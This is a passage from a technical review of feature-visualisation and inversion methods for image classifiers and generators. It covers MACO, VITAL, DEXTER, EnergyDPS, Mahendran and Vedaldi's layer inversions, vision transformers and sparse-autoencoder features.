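Fel and colleagues calculate r once, as the average magnitude of each wave over a large set of photographs such as ImageNet, then keep it fixed. The search adjusts only the phases φ, which halves the number of variables and leaves no penalty weight to tune. The search can therefore move the stripes of a fine wave but cannot strengthen them. This still leaves plenty of freedom, because an edge appears wherever the stripes of many waves line up. They cite psychology experiments in which people relied much more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects.

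MACO needs only two transformations, a little uniform noise and a random crop that covers 25% of the image on average. The search runs for 256 steps and also produces a transparency map. Backpropagation has to compute the gradient for the pixels before the gradient for the phases, so the algorithm can store the pixel gradients and average them over the run. Regions with small average gradients had little effect on the unit, and the final picture shows them as transparent.

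To test the method, Fel and colleagues generated 500 images for each of three networks, with each image representing one ImageNet class. They measured how far each image lay from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. They also calculated the FID, which is the distance between the set of generated images and a set of real ones in a separate network's representation. They then gave the images to six other classifiers and recorded how often these chose the intended class. Each cell of the table gives MACO's result first and the Fourier method's second. The last row averages the published figures for the six classifiers.

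| Measure | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class photographs (lower is better) | 1473 / 1815 | 1097 / 1817 | 1248 / 1837 |
| FID (lower is better) | 231 / 250 | 242 / 258 | 313 / 318 |
| Accuracy of six other classifiers | 81% / 40% | 64% / 40% | 91% / 38% |

FID improves only slightly, and hardly at all for ResNetV2. The gains in the last row are large, and people who saw MACO images also predicted the networks' behaviour better than those who saw Fourier images. But higher agreement among classifiers doesn't always mean a more accurate visualisation. If one network responds to an unusual feature, an image that accurately shows that feature would lower the score because the other six networks would not classify it the same way.

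Fel and colleagues also removed the parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT. The full method reached a class logit of 5.1 and an FID of 211. Without the transparency map, the crops and the noise, the logit rose to 11.7, but the FID worsened to 325. So the images that most resemble photographs do not excite the unit most, even when all the images share the same wave magnitudes.

The fixed magnitudes also prevent MACO from producing some correct images. Suppose a unit responds to a fine wire mesh that fills the frame. A photograph of such a mesh has much stronger fine waves than the average photograph, and MACO cannot produce waves that strong. Fel and colleagues concede that revealing a feature on which a network wrongly relies may require an image outside the natural spectrum.

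### VITAL: matching activations from real photographs

MACO controls how strong each wave is but not how often a motif appears. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that MACO's images for ResNet50 and a large vision transformer were still highly repetitive. They attributed the repetition to the goal of maximising activation. If one dog face raises a unit's activation and a second raises it further, the search will keep adding faces.

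VITAL drops this goal and looks for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution, channel by channel, as those of a set of reference photographs. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the crops of training photographs that activate it most strongly, with no more than one crop from each photograph.

VITAL compares the generated image with a reference by sorting their channel values. Suppose a channel has four positions, and the generated image gives it the values (8, 1, 9, 7) because it contains three dog faces. A reference photograph with one face gives the values 0, 1, 1 and 8 in ascending order. VITAL assigns the smallest reference value to the position with the smallest generated value, the next smallest to the next, and so on, which gives the target (1, 0, 8, 1). The loss is the mean squared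 difference between the generated values and the target, here (49 + 1 + 1 + 36)/4 = 21.75. Most of it comes from the first and last positions, so the gradient weakens two of the faces and leaves the strongest almost unchanged. The remaining face may be anywhere in the picture, because VITAL matches values by rank regardless of their position in the reference. With several references, VITAL averages their sorted lists first.

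Matching whole distributions can add irrelevant features to the visualisation of a unit inside the network. If a unit responds to beaks and most photographs of birds show grass, the references will also activate the grass channels, and matching them would put grass in the picture. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance before comparing the distributions. They calculate relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the target unit's activation among the units of earlier layers according to their contributions. Channels that respond to grass but contribute nothing to the beak unit then have values near zero, so they have almost no effect on the comparison.

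Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL on three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, and report clearer pictures than those from MACO and the Fourier method on all five. They also compared it with DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses statistics of real photographs but does not work on vision transformers. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce a class image, including the time to process the references, while MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds and DeepInversion one to three minutes. For a unit inside the network, VITAL takes two to three minutes. All the methods, including VITAL, have trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

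In exchange, the user needs suitable photographs, and the choice of photographs limits what the picture can show. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel whose nine top-ranked images were dog faces, although it also responded to flowers. VITAL would take its references from the top of the same ranking, so it would probably show dogs and miss the flowers too. The relevance weights can remove content that the unit ignores, such as grass, but they cannot add flowers if none of the references contain them.

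### Searching the input of an image generator

A more radical solution is to generate the image with a second network. An image generator G turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image G(z), and after training, nearly all its outputs look like photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the Preferred Inputs for Neurons in Neural Networks via Deep Generator Networks*, kept both networks fixed and searched for the z that maximises the activation s(G(z)). Backpropagation runs from the unit through the classifier to the pixels, then through the generator to z. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2017), Nguyen and colleagues added a learned model of which values of z are likely, because extreme values lead to poor or monotonous pictures.

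This approach almost rules out pixel noise, because the generator does not produce it. However, the generator also determines whatever in the image the unit does not. If it was trained on photographs of dogs on lawns, it will probably draw a lawn around the dog, and the viewer cannot tell from the picture whether the unit responds to grass. Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues both reject generators for this reason. Fel and colleagues also left them out of their benchmark, because a generator's images would get better FID scores whether or not they explained anything.

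### Steering a diffusion model with words

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from noisy photographs. To produce a new image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often guided by a text prompt. One can therefore search for a prompt whose images activate the unit. DiffExplainer, by Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, adjusts a "soft prompt", a list of vectors that replaces the words in the prompt but need not correspond to real words.

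In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) wanted a text that people can read. They give BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, a sentence with gaps to complete. They place a soft prompt before the sentence to influence the choice of words, and adjust only this prompt. The diffusion model Stable Diffusion turns the completed sentence into an image, which the classifier under study scores. A differentiable approximation to the choice of words lets the gradient flow back to the soft prompt.

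In practice, this gradient was too weak to be much use, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a second loss. For each gap, DEXTER records the unit's average activation on the images produced with each word that has filled it. The word with the highest average becomes a provisional answer, and the second loss trains the soft prompt to make BERT choose it. At the end, another model captions the images and summarises the captions as a written report.

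They tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes. For 15 of them, people had labelled the relevant features as core, meaning part of the object, and for the other 15 as spurious, such as a typical background. For each class, they generated 100 images and counted how many activated it.

| Prompt | Spurious features | Core features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43 | 86 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41 | 79 |
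| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33 | 48 |
| DEXTER | 63 | 88 |

For core features, DEXTER does only slightly better than the class name alone. Its advantage is larger for classes where the classifier relies on something other than the object. In one network, the five most active features for "dog sled" were all spurious, and none included a sled. The results vary a lot between classes, with a standard deviation of 31 images for the spurious group. Without the second loss, the average over both groups falls from 75 to 12.

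DEXTER's words were also useful for a blond-hair classifier that had seen few blond men in training. Carnemolla and colleagues used the words to pick out photographs on which the classifier might do badly, then trained a new classifier with extra emphasis on them. The new classifier's accuracy on its worst group was 91.3%, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training and 90.0% after training with the true group labels. This is better evidence than a convincing picture, because words unrelated to the classifier's weakness would not have helped find the right photographs.

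DEXTER needs no training data, but it takes about ten minutes per class. More fundamentally, it can only show what a few words can describe, such as "dog on snow". Many units inside a network respond to patterns that are hard to put into words, such as a particular curve at a particular angle.

### How far to move away from natural images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat all these methods as answers to one mathematical question. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) the activation of the unit. They argue that an explanation should be a whole distribution of images, q. Its average activation should reach a required level m, and apart from that it should stay as close to p as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

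KL(q‖p) = Σ_x q(x) · log( q(x)/p(x) )

This is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The best q turns out to have a simple form:

q_β(x) = p(x) · exp(β·s(x)) / Z(β)

Z(β) is the sum of p(x)·exp(β·s(x)) over all images, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is zero or positive and is set so that the average activation equals m. If natural images already reach m on average, β is 0 and q equals p.

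The proof takes only a few lines. Writing out the divergence between any candidate q and q_β gives

KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − β·E_q[s] + log Z(β)

where E_q[s] is the average activation under q. The left side cannot be negative, so KL(q‖p) is at least β·E_q[s] − log Z(β). Every permitted q has an average of at least m, so its divergence from p is at least β·m − log Z(β). The distribution q_β has exactly this divergence, and no other distribution does as well.

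A toy example with three kinds of image illustrates the effect of β. Empty lawns make up 90% of the images, whole dogs 9% and close-ups of a snout 1%. For these three kinds, a unit has activations of 0, 3 and 5.

| β | Lawn (s = 0) | Dog (s = 3) | Snout (s = 5) | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 28% | 9% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 21% | 43% | 35% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 14% | 86% | 4.7 |

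At β = 1, the dog excites the unit less than the snout does but is still more common, because it was nine times as common to begin with. The snout becomes more common at about β = 1.1. As β grows without limit, only the snout remains, which is what activation maximisation would give.

Picking the highest-activating photographs from a dataset applies a hard cutoff instead of a gradual one. If we keep only the images with activations above 2, the dog has a 90% share and the snout 10%. The average activation is 3.2 and the divergence from the natural distribution 2.30. The formula reaches the same average with a divergence of 1.77. Zhou, Luo and colleagues prove that its divergence is never higher than that of a cutoff with the same average. They also point out that a small change in a cutoff can replace many of the selected photographs, while q_β changes smoothly.

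The penalty methods fit into the same scheme. Maximising s(x) − λR(x), where R is a penalty with weight λ, is the same as maximising exp(s(x) − λR(x)), so the factor exp(−λR(x)) takes the place of p(x). The penalties of Mahendran and Vedaldi are a rough model of photographs, because they make a plain grey rectangle the most probable image.

### Why one best image can mislead

The highest point of a distribution may not look like a typical sample from it. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we toss it 1,000 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads because there are far more sequences like that, even though each one is less probable.

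Zhou, Luo and colleagues prove a similar result for images of random noise. If each of the 154,587 numbers in an AlexNet input follows a standard normal distribution, the most probable image is all zeros, while a typical one has a length of about 393. The probability that an image has less than half that length is at most exp(−9 × 154,587/64), or about exp(−21,700). Photographs are not random noise, so this proves only that the most probable image can be unrepresentative.

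They also describe a unit in a real network. At moderate activations, its images showed green surfaces with white lines, like a tennis court, often without a ball. At high activations, a ball always appeared, and the surroundings varied. Anyone who saw only the image that activated the unit most would call it a ball detector and miss its response to courts.

### EnergyDPS: the activation as a guide

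To draw samples from q_β, Zhou, Luo and colleagues use a diffusion model without any text as their p(x). Their sampler, EnergyDPS, starts from noise and repeats these steps:

1. Let the diffusion model estimate the finished image x̂₀ from the current noisy one.
2. Run the network under study on x̂₀ and compute the activation s(x̂₀).
3. Find the gradient of this activation with respect to the noisy image by backpropagating through both networks.
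4. Take the diffusion model's ordinary step towards a cleaner image, then add the gradient, multiplied by β and a step size.

The procedure needs no additional training, so it works for any unit whose activation has a gradient. But it only approximates q_β, because exact guidance would require the ratio between the guided and unguided distributions at every noise level, which nobody can calculate for real images. In the experiments, guidance is also switched off whenever the activation exceeds a preset limit, a rule that is not part of the formula.

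They tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a vision network trained on unlabelled images. Because a single channel often responds to several unrelated things, they first trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's output as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They then used the strength of one entry as the activation. The table gives averages for 100 randomly chosen entries, with all methods tuned to similar activations. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic scores for image quality.

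| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Seconds per image | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 48 | 7.6 GiB |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 217 | 25.9 GiB |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 96 | 14.2 GiB |

EnergyDPS has the best scores, although its lead over DiffExplainer in NRQM is tiny. It also leads MACO in QualiCLIP, but in a later layer the two were almost equal, at 0.428 and 0.427. Searching all of ImageNet for the best photographs took 4,252 seconds. For one wing-like entry, DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. This supports the suspicion that words are too coarse for such patterns.

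The quality scores are weak evidence that the pictures explain the network. Zhou, Luo and colleagues repeated the test with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, which makes it a poor model of natural images in general. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but NRQM fell only from 6.78 to 6.74. Because NRQM changed so little, we can't learn much from it about what the unit responds to.

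### What comes from the unit and what from the prior

These researchers mainly disagree about how much a natural-image prior should contribute to a picture. Fel and colleagues want it to contribute as little as possible, so that whatever appears comes from the network under study. Zhou, Luo and colleagues reply that every penalty is a prior and introduces its own artefacts, such as excessive smoothness. They argue that if some prior is unavoidable, it should be the distribution of real photographs, because people can interpret photographs and the network learned from them.

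A strong prior can make a unit seem to respond to a feature that does not affect it, as an example using the formula for q_β shows. Suppose that 10% of natural images show a beak. Grass appears in 80% of these and in 20% of all others, or 26% of images overall. A unit has an activation of 3 for a beak and 0 otherwise, and grass has no effect on it. At β = 1, beaks appear in 69% of the samples and grass in 61%, even if the sampler works correctly. Grass becomes more common only because it accompanies beaks in the prior, but a viewer would reasonably conclude that the unit responds to it.

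Zhou, Luo and colleagues showed that a unit can leave much of a picture undetermined. They guided the same sampler with both a transcoder entry and a text about a great white shark. As they strengthened the text's influence, the content of the images changed completely, although the entry's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They present this as an argument against adding texts or class labels to the objective. The argument also applies to the diffusion model, since very different pictures can produce a high activation and something other than the unit has to determine which one is generated.

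A weak prior avoids such additions but often produces a pattern that nobody can interpret. Viewers may then read something into it, so the added content comes from them instead of a generator. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk for their own method, which may miss evidence that the network uses but that never occurs in natural images.

### Networks that need little prior

How strong the prior has to be also depends on the network. Adversarial training changes each training photograph slightly, in the way that most increases the network's error, and trains the network to give the correct answer anyway. The resulting networks, called robust, are insensitive to the faint, fine patterns that make ordinary pre-images look like noise, so a search has to change larger structures to raise an activation.

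*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom et al., 2019) showed that plain gradient descent on robust networks gives natural-looking pre-images with little or no penalty. The prior is in the network's weights, so there is no separate generator that could add details such as a lawn. But this helps only someone who can choose the network, because a robust version of a classifier has different weights from the original and its pre-images do not explain the original's decisions. Robust training can also lower accuracy on ordinary photographs.

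### Which prior for which purpose

The simple penalties remain a good choice for AlexNet and VGG, and for inverting the early layers of any network. A generator might replace the real detail in an early layer's code with invented detail. In a deep layer, a strong prior will fill in whatever the code has lost with plausible content, which defeats the purpose of inversion.

MACO is a good first choice for someone who suspects that a modern classifier relies on a strange texture or some other unexpected pattern. If the pattern might be finer than anything in an average photograph, another run with the magnitudes left free is worthwhile, even if the result is ugly. VITAL is better for producing a readable picture of what a class typically looks like to the network, but it needs photographs, and the user should keep in mind that they shape the result. DEXTER is suited to finding a shortcut that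 can be named, such as snow for "dog sled", especially when the training data is unavailable.

For units inside a network, EnergyDPS has the advantage of showing a range of images. It makes sense to generate several at low, medium and high activations, since the tennis example shows that the content can change as the activation rises, and to compare them with unguided images from the same diffusion model. If grass is equally common in both sets, it probably comes from the prior. If it is more common in the guided set, the user can paint over it and run the network again. If the unit responds only to beaks, its activation will stay the same without the grass.

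## What the generated images showed about layers and units

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted two hand-designed codes, HOG and SIFT, and the layers of three neural networks: AlexNet, the 16-layer VGG, and VGG-M, which resembles AlexNet but has more filters and smaller strides. They used only the simple penalties, plus jitter for the networks. They started with HOG and SIFT because they could compare their results with those of an earlier tool, HOGgle.

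### Inverting two hand-designed codes

HOG and SIFT describe a picture by the strength and direction of the edges in small cells. Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt them as convolutional networks so that they could compute the gradient by backpropagation, then inverted the codes of the first 100 validation photographs of ILSVRC 2012. The error in the table is the inversion loss, a normalised squared distance, averaged over the photographs. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

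| Code | Inversion method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | HOGgle | 60.1% ± 2.3 |
| HOG | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 36.6% ± 3.4 |
| HOG with shared edge directions | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 11.6% ± 0.9 |
| Dense SIFT | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 9.4% ± 1.7 |

HOGgle takes two or three seconds per picture, while Mahendran and Vedaldi's search takes about 60 seconds on the same processor. The HOGgle paper also reports trying a direct search, which did no better than HOGgle itself. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that their search did better because of their choice of penalties and use of exact derivatives.

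Ordinary HOG counts each edge entirely towards the nearest of 18 directions. The version in the third row divides each edge between neighbouring directions, as SIFT does, and this cuts the error by two thirds. One likely reason is that slightly rotating an edge usually doesn't change the ordinary HOG code, so the gradient gives the search little guidance. A high error can therefore mean that a code is hard to match, even if it contains a lot of information.

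A low error doesn't guarantee a detailed reconstruction. The last two rows have similar errors, but the SIFT reconstructions show much more detail than the HOG ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute this to HOG's stronger normalisation, which discards more of the image.

### Checking the inversions of AlexNet

They repeated the test on every layer of AlexNet with several values of C, the weight of the match relative to the penalties. With a large enough C, the error stayed between 10% and 20% even in the deepest layers, so AlexNet is not much harder to invert than HOG. They suggest that its non-linear steps are fairly benign, which might also explain why gradient descent can train such networks.

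A pixel comparison would have penalised the differences the researchers were looking for. For example, if a layer gives the same code to a fox whether or not its head is turned slightly, a blur halfway between the two poses might still score better than a sharp image with the wrong pose. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs, in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*. Reconstructions from DETR's late stages had a higher pixel error than the average of all photographs, a structureless grey picture, yet still showed recognisable objects.

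Because the formula squares the distance, an error of 20% means that the difference between the codes is about 45% as long as the target code. To find out whether this matters, Mahendran and Vedaldi measured classification consistency, the share of reconstructions that the network assigns to the same class as the original photograph. With the right C for each layer, this share was above 0.8 in most cases.

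This result is most informative for the early layers, where a small mismatch in the code could grow as it passes through the rest of the network. In the last layer, the code consists of the class scores, so a close match almost guarantees the same class. Classification consistency also does not show whether a reconstruction looks natural, because a noisy picture with the right code would get the same class.

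Another concern was that some runs might get stuck at poor solutions. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each of 24 photographs from 24 random starts and calculated the standard deviation of the error for each photograph. The standard deviation averaged about 0.02 or less, except at C = 1. They could therefore treat different reconstructions from one code as equally good and attribute their differences to the layer. But they chose C = 1 for the deepest layers, where they relied on classification consistency instead.

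### Whether the penalties made the pictures clearer

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the penalties made the reconstructions easier to understand. They used 25 validation photographs and inverted four AlexNet layers: the first pooling layer, the third ReLU, the last pooling layer and the class scores. They made each reconstruction with no penalties, with weak ones (C = 100) and with strong ones (C = 1). None of the thirteen participants knew this line of research, and some had no experience with computer vision. On each trial, a participant saw two versions of the same reconstruction and picked the one "whose content is more easily understood". The study excluded each participant's first five votes.

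People preferred at least a weak penalty in all four layers and clearly favoured the strong one in the deepest layer. This supports the settings described earlier, in which C falls with depth.

However, the participants only stated a preference. Nobody checked whether they had understood the content, so they could have preferred a smooth picture even if it misrepresented the code. The study also covered only one network and one family of penalties. Later studies gave people tasks with right and wrong answers.

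### From the first layer to the class scores

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested the layers mainly on a photograph of a red fox. They recovered it almost exactly from the first few layers of all three networks. The reconstructions became fuzzier with depth, but they still showed details of this particular fox up to the last convolutional and pooling layers.

The results change at AlexNet's three fully connected layers, usually called fc6, fc7 and fc8, which have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs. Inverting them gives fox parts that are similar but not identical to those in the photograph, and the parts no longer form one animal. This fits the structure of these layers, which have no grid of positions.

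Surprisingly, even fc8, whose 1,000 outputs are the class scores, seemed to preserve some details of the individual photograph. Unlike a single label, the full list of scores also shows how strongly the image resembles each of the other 999 classes, which can restrict colours, textures and surroundings. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the preserved detail by eye and did not measure how much was left.

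The other two networks went through the same stages. VGG-M gave sharper images than AlexNet, probably because of its denser filters. The 16-layer VGG lost detail more gradually. Although many more layers come before them, the three convolutional layers in its last block gave reconstructions similar to those from AlexNet's conv5. The fox's eyes and nose were clearer in the VGG reconstructions.

Some inversions of VGG's fully connected layers contained large green areas. Mahendran and Vedaldi think these come from the network, since the penalties treat all colour channels equally. The range penalty would pull an unconstrained area towards the mean colour, roughly grey.

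They also inverted selected parts of a code in CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. When they used only the central 5 by 5 positions of a convolutional layer, the penalties left the rest of the picture blank. In some layers, the visible area was much smaller than the theoretical receptive field, which fits the finding that pixels near the field's edge have little influence. CaffeNet's early filters form two separate groups, and inverting each group alone showed that one mainly captures colour and the other sharp edges and brightness. This specialisation emerged in training and was not designed.

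### Comparing several reconstructions from one code

A single reconstruction cannot show which of its details the code determined. If a bird's left leg is bent in the picture, the code may have required this, or the search may have produced it by chance. If the leg is bent in one reconstruction and straight in another that matches the code equally well, the layer evidently does not encode the difference.

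Mahendran and Vedaldi made four reconstructions from each of three VGG layers. For a photograph of a spoonbill, a wading bird, the reconstructions from the second convolution of the last block showed the bird in slightly different poses, with its legs in different positions. For a piece of abstract art, every reconstruction had the same texture, but the corners, edges and coloured patches were in different places. The training set, ImageNet, contains no such patterns, so the layer's features are general enough to describe kinds of pictures the network wasn't trained on.

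Images generated from fc7 varied much more. The spoonbill and a monkey appeared as several copies or loose parts at different positions and sizes. The monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the photograph, and the patches of the abstract picture were about 70% larger. The network represents all these images very similarly at this depth, so it can recognise a monkey whether or not the eyes, nose and mouth are in the right places.

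Differences between four versions can prove that a layer ignores something. The layer doesn't necessarily need a feature that appears in all four, since the feature may be there because the penalties favour it or because the searches have similar starting points.

### What single units respond to

Activation maximisation showed a similar increase in complexity. In VGG-M, units in the first convolutional layer responded to coloured edges and blobs, while units in the third to fifth layers responded to intricate patterns. In the 16-layer VGG, the patterns became complex more gradually and had stronger colours and tiny blobs. Mahendran and Vedaldi attributed the strong colours to the network's lack of normalisation layers.

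Some of the deeper patterns resembled objects or parts of objects, but most had no obvious meaning. Yosinski and colleagues had published images of units that people could easily interpret, such as the face channel. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed the first filters of each layer rather than picking such units by hand. The order of the filters is unrelated to how clear they are, so this selection gives a fairer impression of a typical unit. They were not surprised that most patterns were hard to interpret, because a network can represent something through a combination of units that have no clear meaning individually.

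Different random starts also gave different images for the same unit. For one unit, the results were four variants of a vehicle wheel that differed in shape and style. This variation makes it more convincing to interpret the unit as responding to wheels, because a wheel is what the four images have in common.

The images generated for class outputs were easier to recognise. Those for "black swan", "goose" and "tree frog" contained clear parts of the animals, and sometimes several whole animals, but jumbled together. This is consistent with the inversions of fc7, where the layout of the parts mattered little. VGG produced larger objects than the other networks, with the birds' feathers and the frog's rough skin clearly visible.

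### Caricatures

Unlike activation maximisation, caricatures show combinations of units. Mahendran and Vedaldi made caricatures of the red fox using VGG-M. The first layers only strengthened the colours. The second convolutional layer emphasised long, straight structures, the fourth emphasised round ones, and the fifth emphasised the fox's head. The fully connected layers added several fox heads to the background.

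The extra heads again show that these layers react to a fox's head almost anywhere in the picture. They do not show that the network had detected heads in the background of the original photograph, because they may have grown out of vague shapes, like the bird in Google's cloud example. Caricatures are therefore useful for comparing layers but unreliable as a guide to what was in a picture.

### Vision transformers

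A vision transformer represents each patch of the photograph by a vector, which contains 768 numbers in ViT-B/16, the usual test model. Each block first mixes information between patches through self-attention, then processes each patch vector separately with a feed-forward layer. Since any patch can influence any other from the first block, the layers might have lost information about position much earlier than in AlexNet.

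Rathjens and colleagues trained a second network to reverse ViT one stage at a time. From the output of ViT's last block, this network recovered the shapes, colours and much of the fine detail of the photograph. ViT classified 60% of these reconstructions correctly, compared with 84% of reconstructions from the output of its first step, a linear conversion of the image patches into vectors. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the patch vectors with noise, the reconstructions had noise in exactly those patches, even when they did this before the first block.

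Early work found that convolutional layers preserve the individual photograph, and ViT's layers preserve it even more strongly. The scrambling seen in AlexNet's fully connected layers does not appear in ViT, but the comparison would be unfair because the output of ViT's last block still has one vector per patch. A trained inverse also gives less information about what a layer ignores, because it tends to produce an average when several images fit the same code. Mahendran and Vedaldi had already raised this objection to such methods.

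DETR behaved quite differently, although it also contains a transformer. When Rathjens and colleagues coloured a stop sign green, it was still green in every reconstruction from ViT, but in those from DETR's later stages it had turned red. A horse changed direction, and a man with a tie acquired a suit. They looked for the cause in three steps:

- DeiT III, which has the same architecture as ViT but learned from a much smaller dataset, kept the details too, so the training data was probably not responsible.
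- DETR still produced typical objects after they had retrained it for classification, which made the task an unlikely cause.
- Its reconstructions became more faithful as they removed the later blocks of the convolutional network that processes the image before the transformer.

This agrees with the gradual loss of detail that Mahendran and Vedaldi saw in convolutional networks. Rathjens and colleagues add that the transformer then amplifies similarities between these already abstract features, so the convolutional part is not the only cause.

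Reconstructions from ViT's last block suggest that its patch vectors preserve local detail, but Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) argue in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* that this block discards positions and works like global average pooling. They applied ViT's final layer to single patch vectors, instead of the extra vector it normally uses, and got the right class for 75.75% of photographs on average, against 84.20% for the normal network. This shows that information about the class reaches every patch, but the patch vectors could also preserve local detail.

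Another inversion method recovers much less. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) describes a backward pass through ViT-B/16 with small trained correction layers between the blocks. On 185 photographs of pets, the correlation between reconstruction and photograph was 0.217, compared with 0.009 when the correction layers were untrained. Increasing the contrast made outlines and the rough layout visible. The method used only 128 dimensions of the code, so the low correlation is not evidence that the code lacked the rest of the information.

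Whether a single unit produces a readable image depends heavily on its layer. Ghiasi and colleagues ran activation maximisation on 38 transformers, again with a total-variation penalty and jitter. They treated one component of the patch vectors as a unit and summed its values over all patches. Inside the attention layers, where each patch has 768 components, the images were mostly high-frequency noise. In the feed-forward layers, which temporarily expand each vector to 3,072 components, the images were readable. They suspect that the network has to pack several concepts into each component in layers with fewer components.

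The readable units followed the same order as in convolutional networks, from edges and textures to parts and whole objects. The image generated for one unit in the fifth block showed gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, that unit responded to the pebbles but not to the lizard. Models trained on images with captions, such as CLIP, had more abstract units, including one that responded to skulls, graves and other pictures related to death.

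Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, found a similar progression in the first five blocks of ViT-B/16. The ViT images for classes such as "ladybug" were more diffuse and harder to interpret than those from three convolutional networks. They attribute this to self-attention, but ViT was also by far the largest of the four models. They also used the Fourier method, which builds images from waves and which Fel and colleagues consider inadequate for current architectures. The diffuse images may therefore be due as much to the Fourier prior as to the network.

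### Features from sparse autoencoders

Mahendran and Vedaldi suggested looking for meaningful patterns of activity across many units and checking them with generated images. Sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to the transcoder in the EnergyDPS experiments, now make this practical. They learn a dictionary of such patterns, called features, and one can generate an image that maximises the strength of a feature instead of the activation of a unit.

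Flovik (2025, *SALVE*) did this for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, after fine-tuning it on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. For one feature, the search first produced round shapes and then objects with the dimpled surface of a golf ball. Flovik also tested features by changing the weights of the final layer. Suppressing a feature for churches reduced accuracy for that class to almost zero and had little effect on the others. This test is stronger evidence than the pictures, although having so few classes makes it easier to find one feature per class. For ViT-B/16, Flovik used heat maps instead of generated images.

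*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in early transformer layers often respond to just a few image patches, sometimes only one. In those cases, the whole photographs with the highest activations are of little use for checking what a feature detects, and it is better to look at the patches themselves.

Even the patch where a feature responds most strongly may not contain what caused the response, because self-attention brings in information from other patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced features in CLIP back to the patches that cause them to activate. One feature that seemed to respond to open mouths also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description. Inserting the patches they identified restored a feature's activation better than inserting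 those with the strongest responses.

The same approach works inside image generators. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) compared ordinary channels with sparse-autoencoder features in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A feature can play different roles at different denoising steps, so they visualised each one at up to three steps where it was particularly active. They searched in the model's compressed image space, which was about ten times as fast as searching in pixel space.

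The images generated for one ordinary channel mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. The channel's activation reached 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal use, so the mixture was not due to a failed search. Sparse-autoencoder features gave clearer images, including roses, cables and human figures. For another feature, the photographs and paintings with the highest activations had no object or texture in common. The generated images for that feature showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, and the photographs and paintings shared this diagonal composition.

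Szokalski and Modrzejewski had to start the search from an image that Stable Diffusion had generated with the feature artificially strengthened, because otherwise they got only noise. Some content might therefore come from the starting image. This is unlikely for the diagonal feature, because strengthening features did not by itself produce a consistent diagonal pattern.

The early convolutional layers of Stable Diffusion were easy to visualise even without a sparse autoencoder. Their units responded to simple shapes and colours, much like those of image classifiers, so features seem to grow more complex with depth in very different networks. The mixed channels fit the earlier observation that most single units have no obvious meaning.

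It is less clear how far sparse autoencoders solve that problem. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the images by eye and tuned their method on the first 30 channels and the first 30 features. Most of the clear examples they present have much higher numbers, such as 9984 for the diagonal feature. Unlike the first filters of each layer that Mahendran and Vedaldi showed, these examples were selected, so they don't show how clear a typical feature would be.

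## Testing whether a generated image tells you what a unit does

Someone who sees eyes and fur in a generated image might conclude that the unit detects dogs. If they are right, the unit should respond strongly to new photographs of dogs and weakly to most others. If the image explains the unit, people who have seen it should predict these responses better than people who haven't. Mahendran and Vedaldi's thirteen-person study recorded only preferences, but later experiments tested such predictions directly.

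### Choosing the photograph that excites the unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested channels of GoogLeNet with images from the Fourier method. On each trial, a participant saw nine generated images that strongly excited one channel and nine that strongly inhibited it. The participant also saw two photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low one, and had to pick the one with the high activation. On other trials, photographs with extreme activations replaced the generated images, or there were no reference images. Guessing gives a score of 50%.

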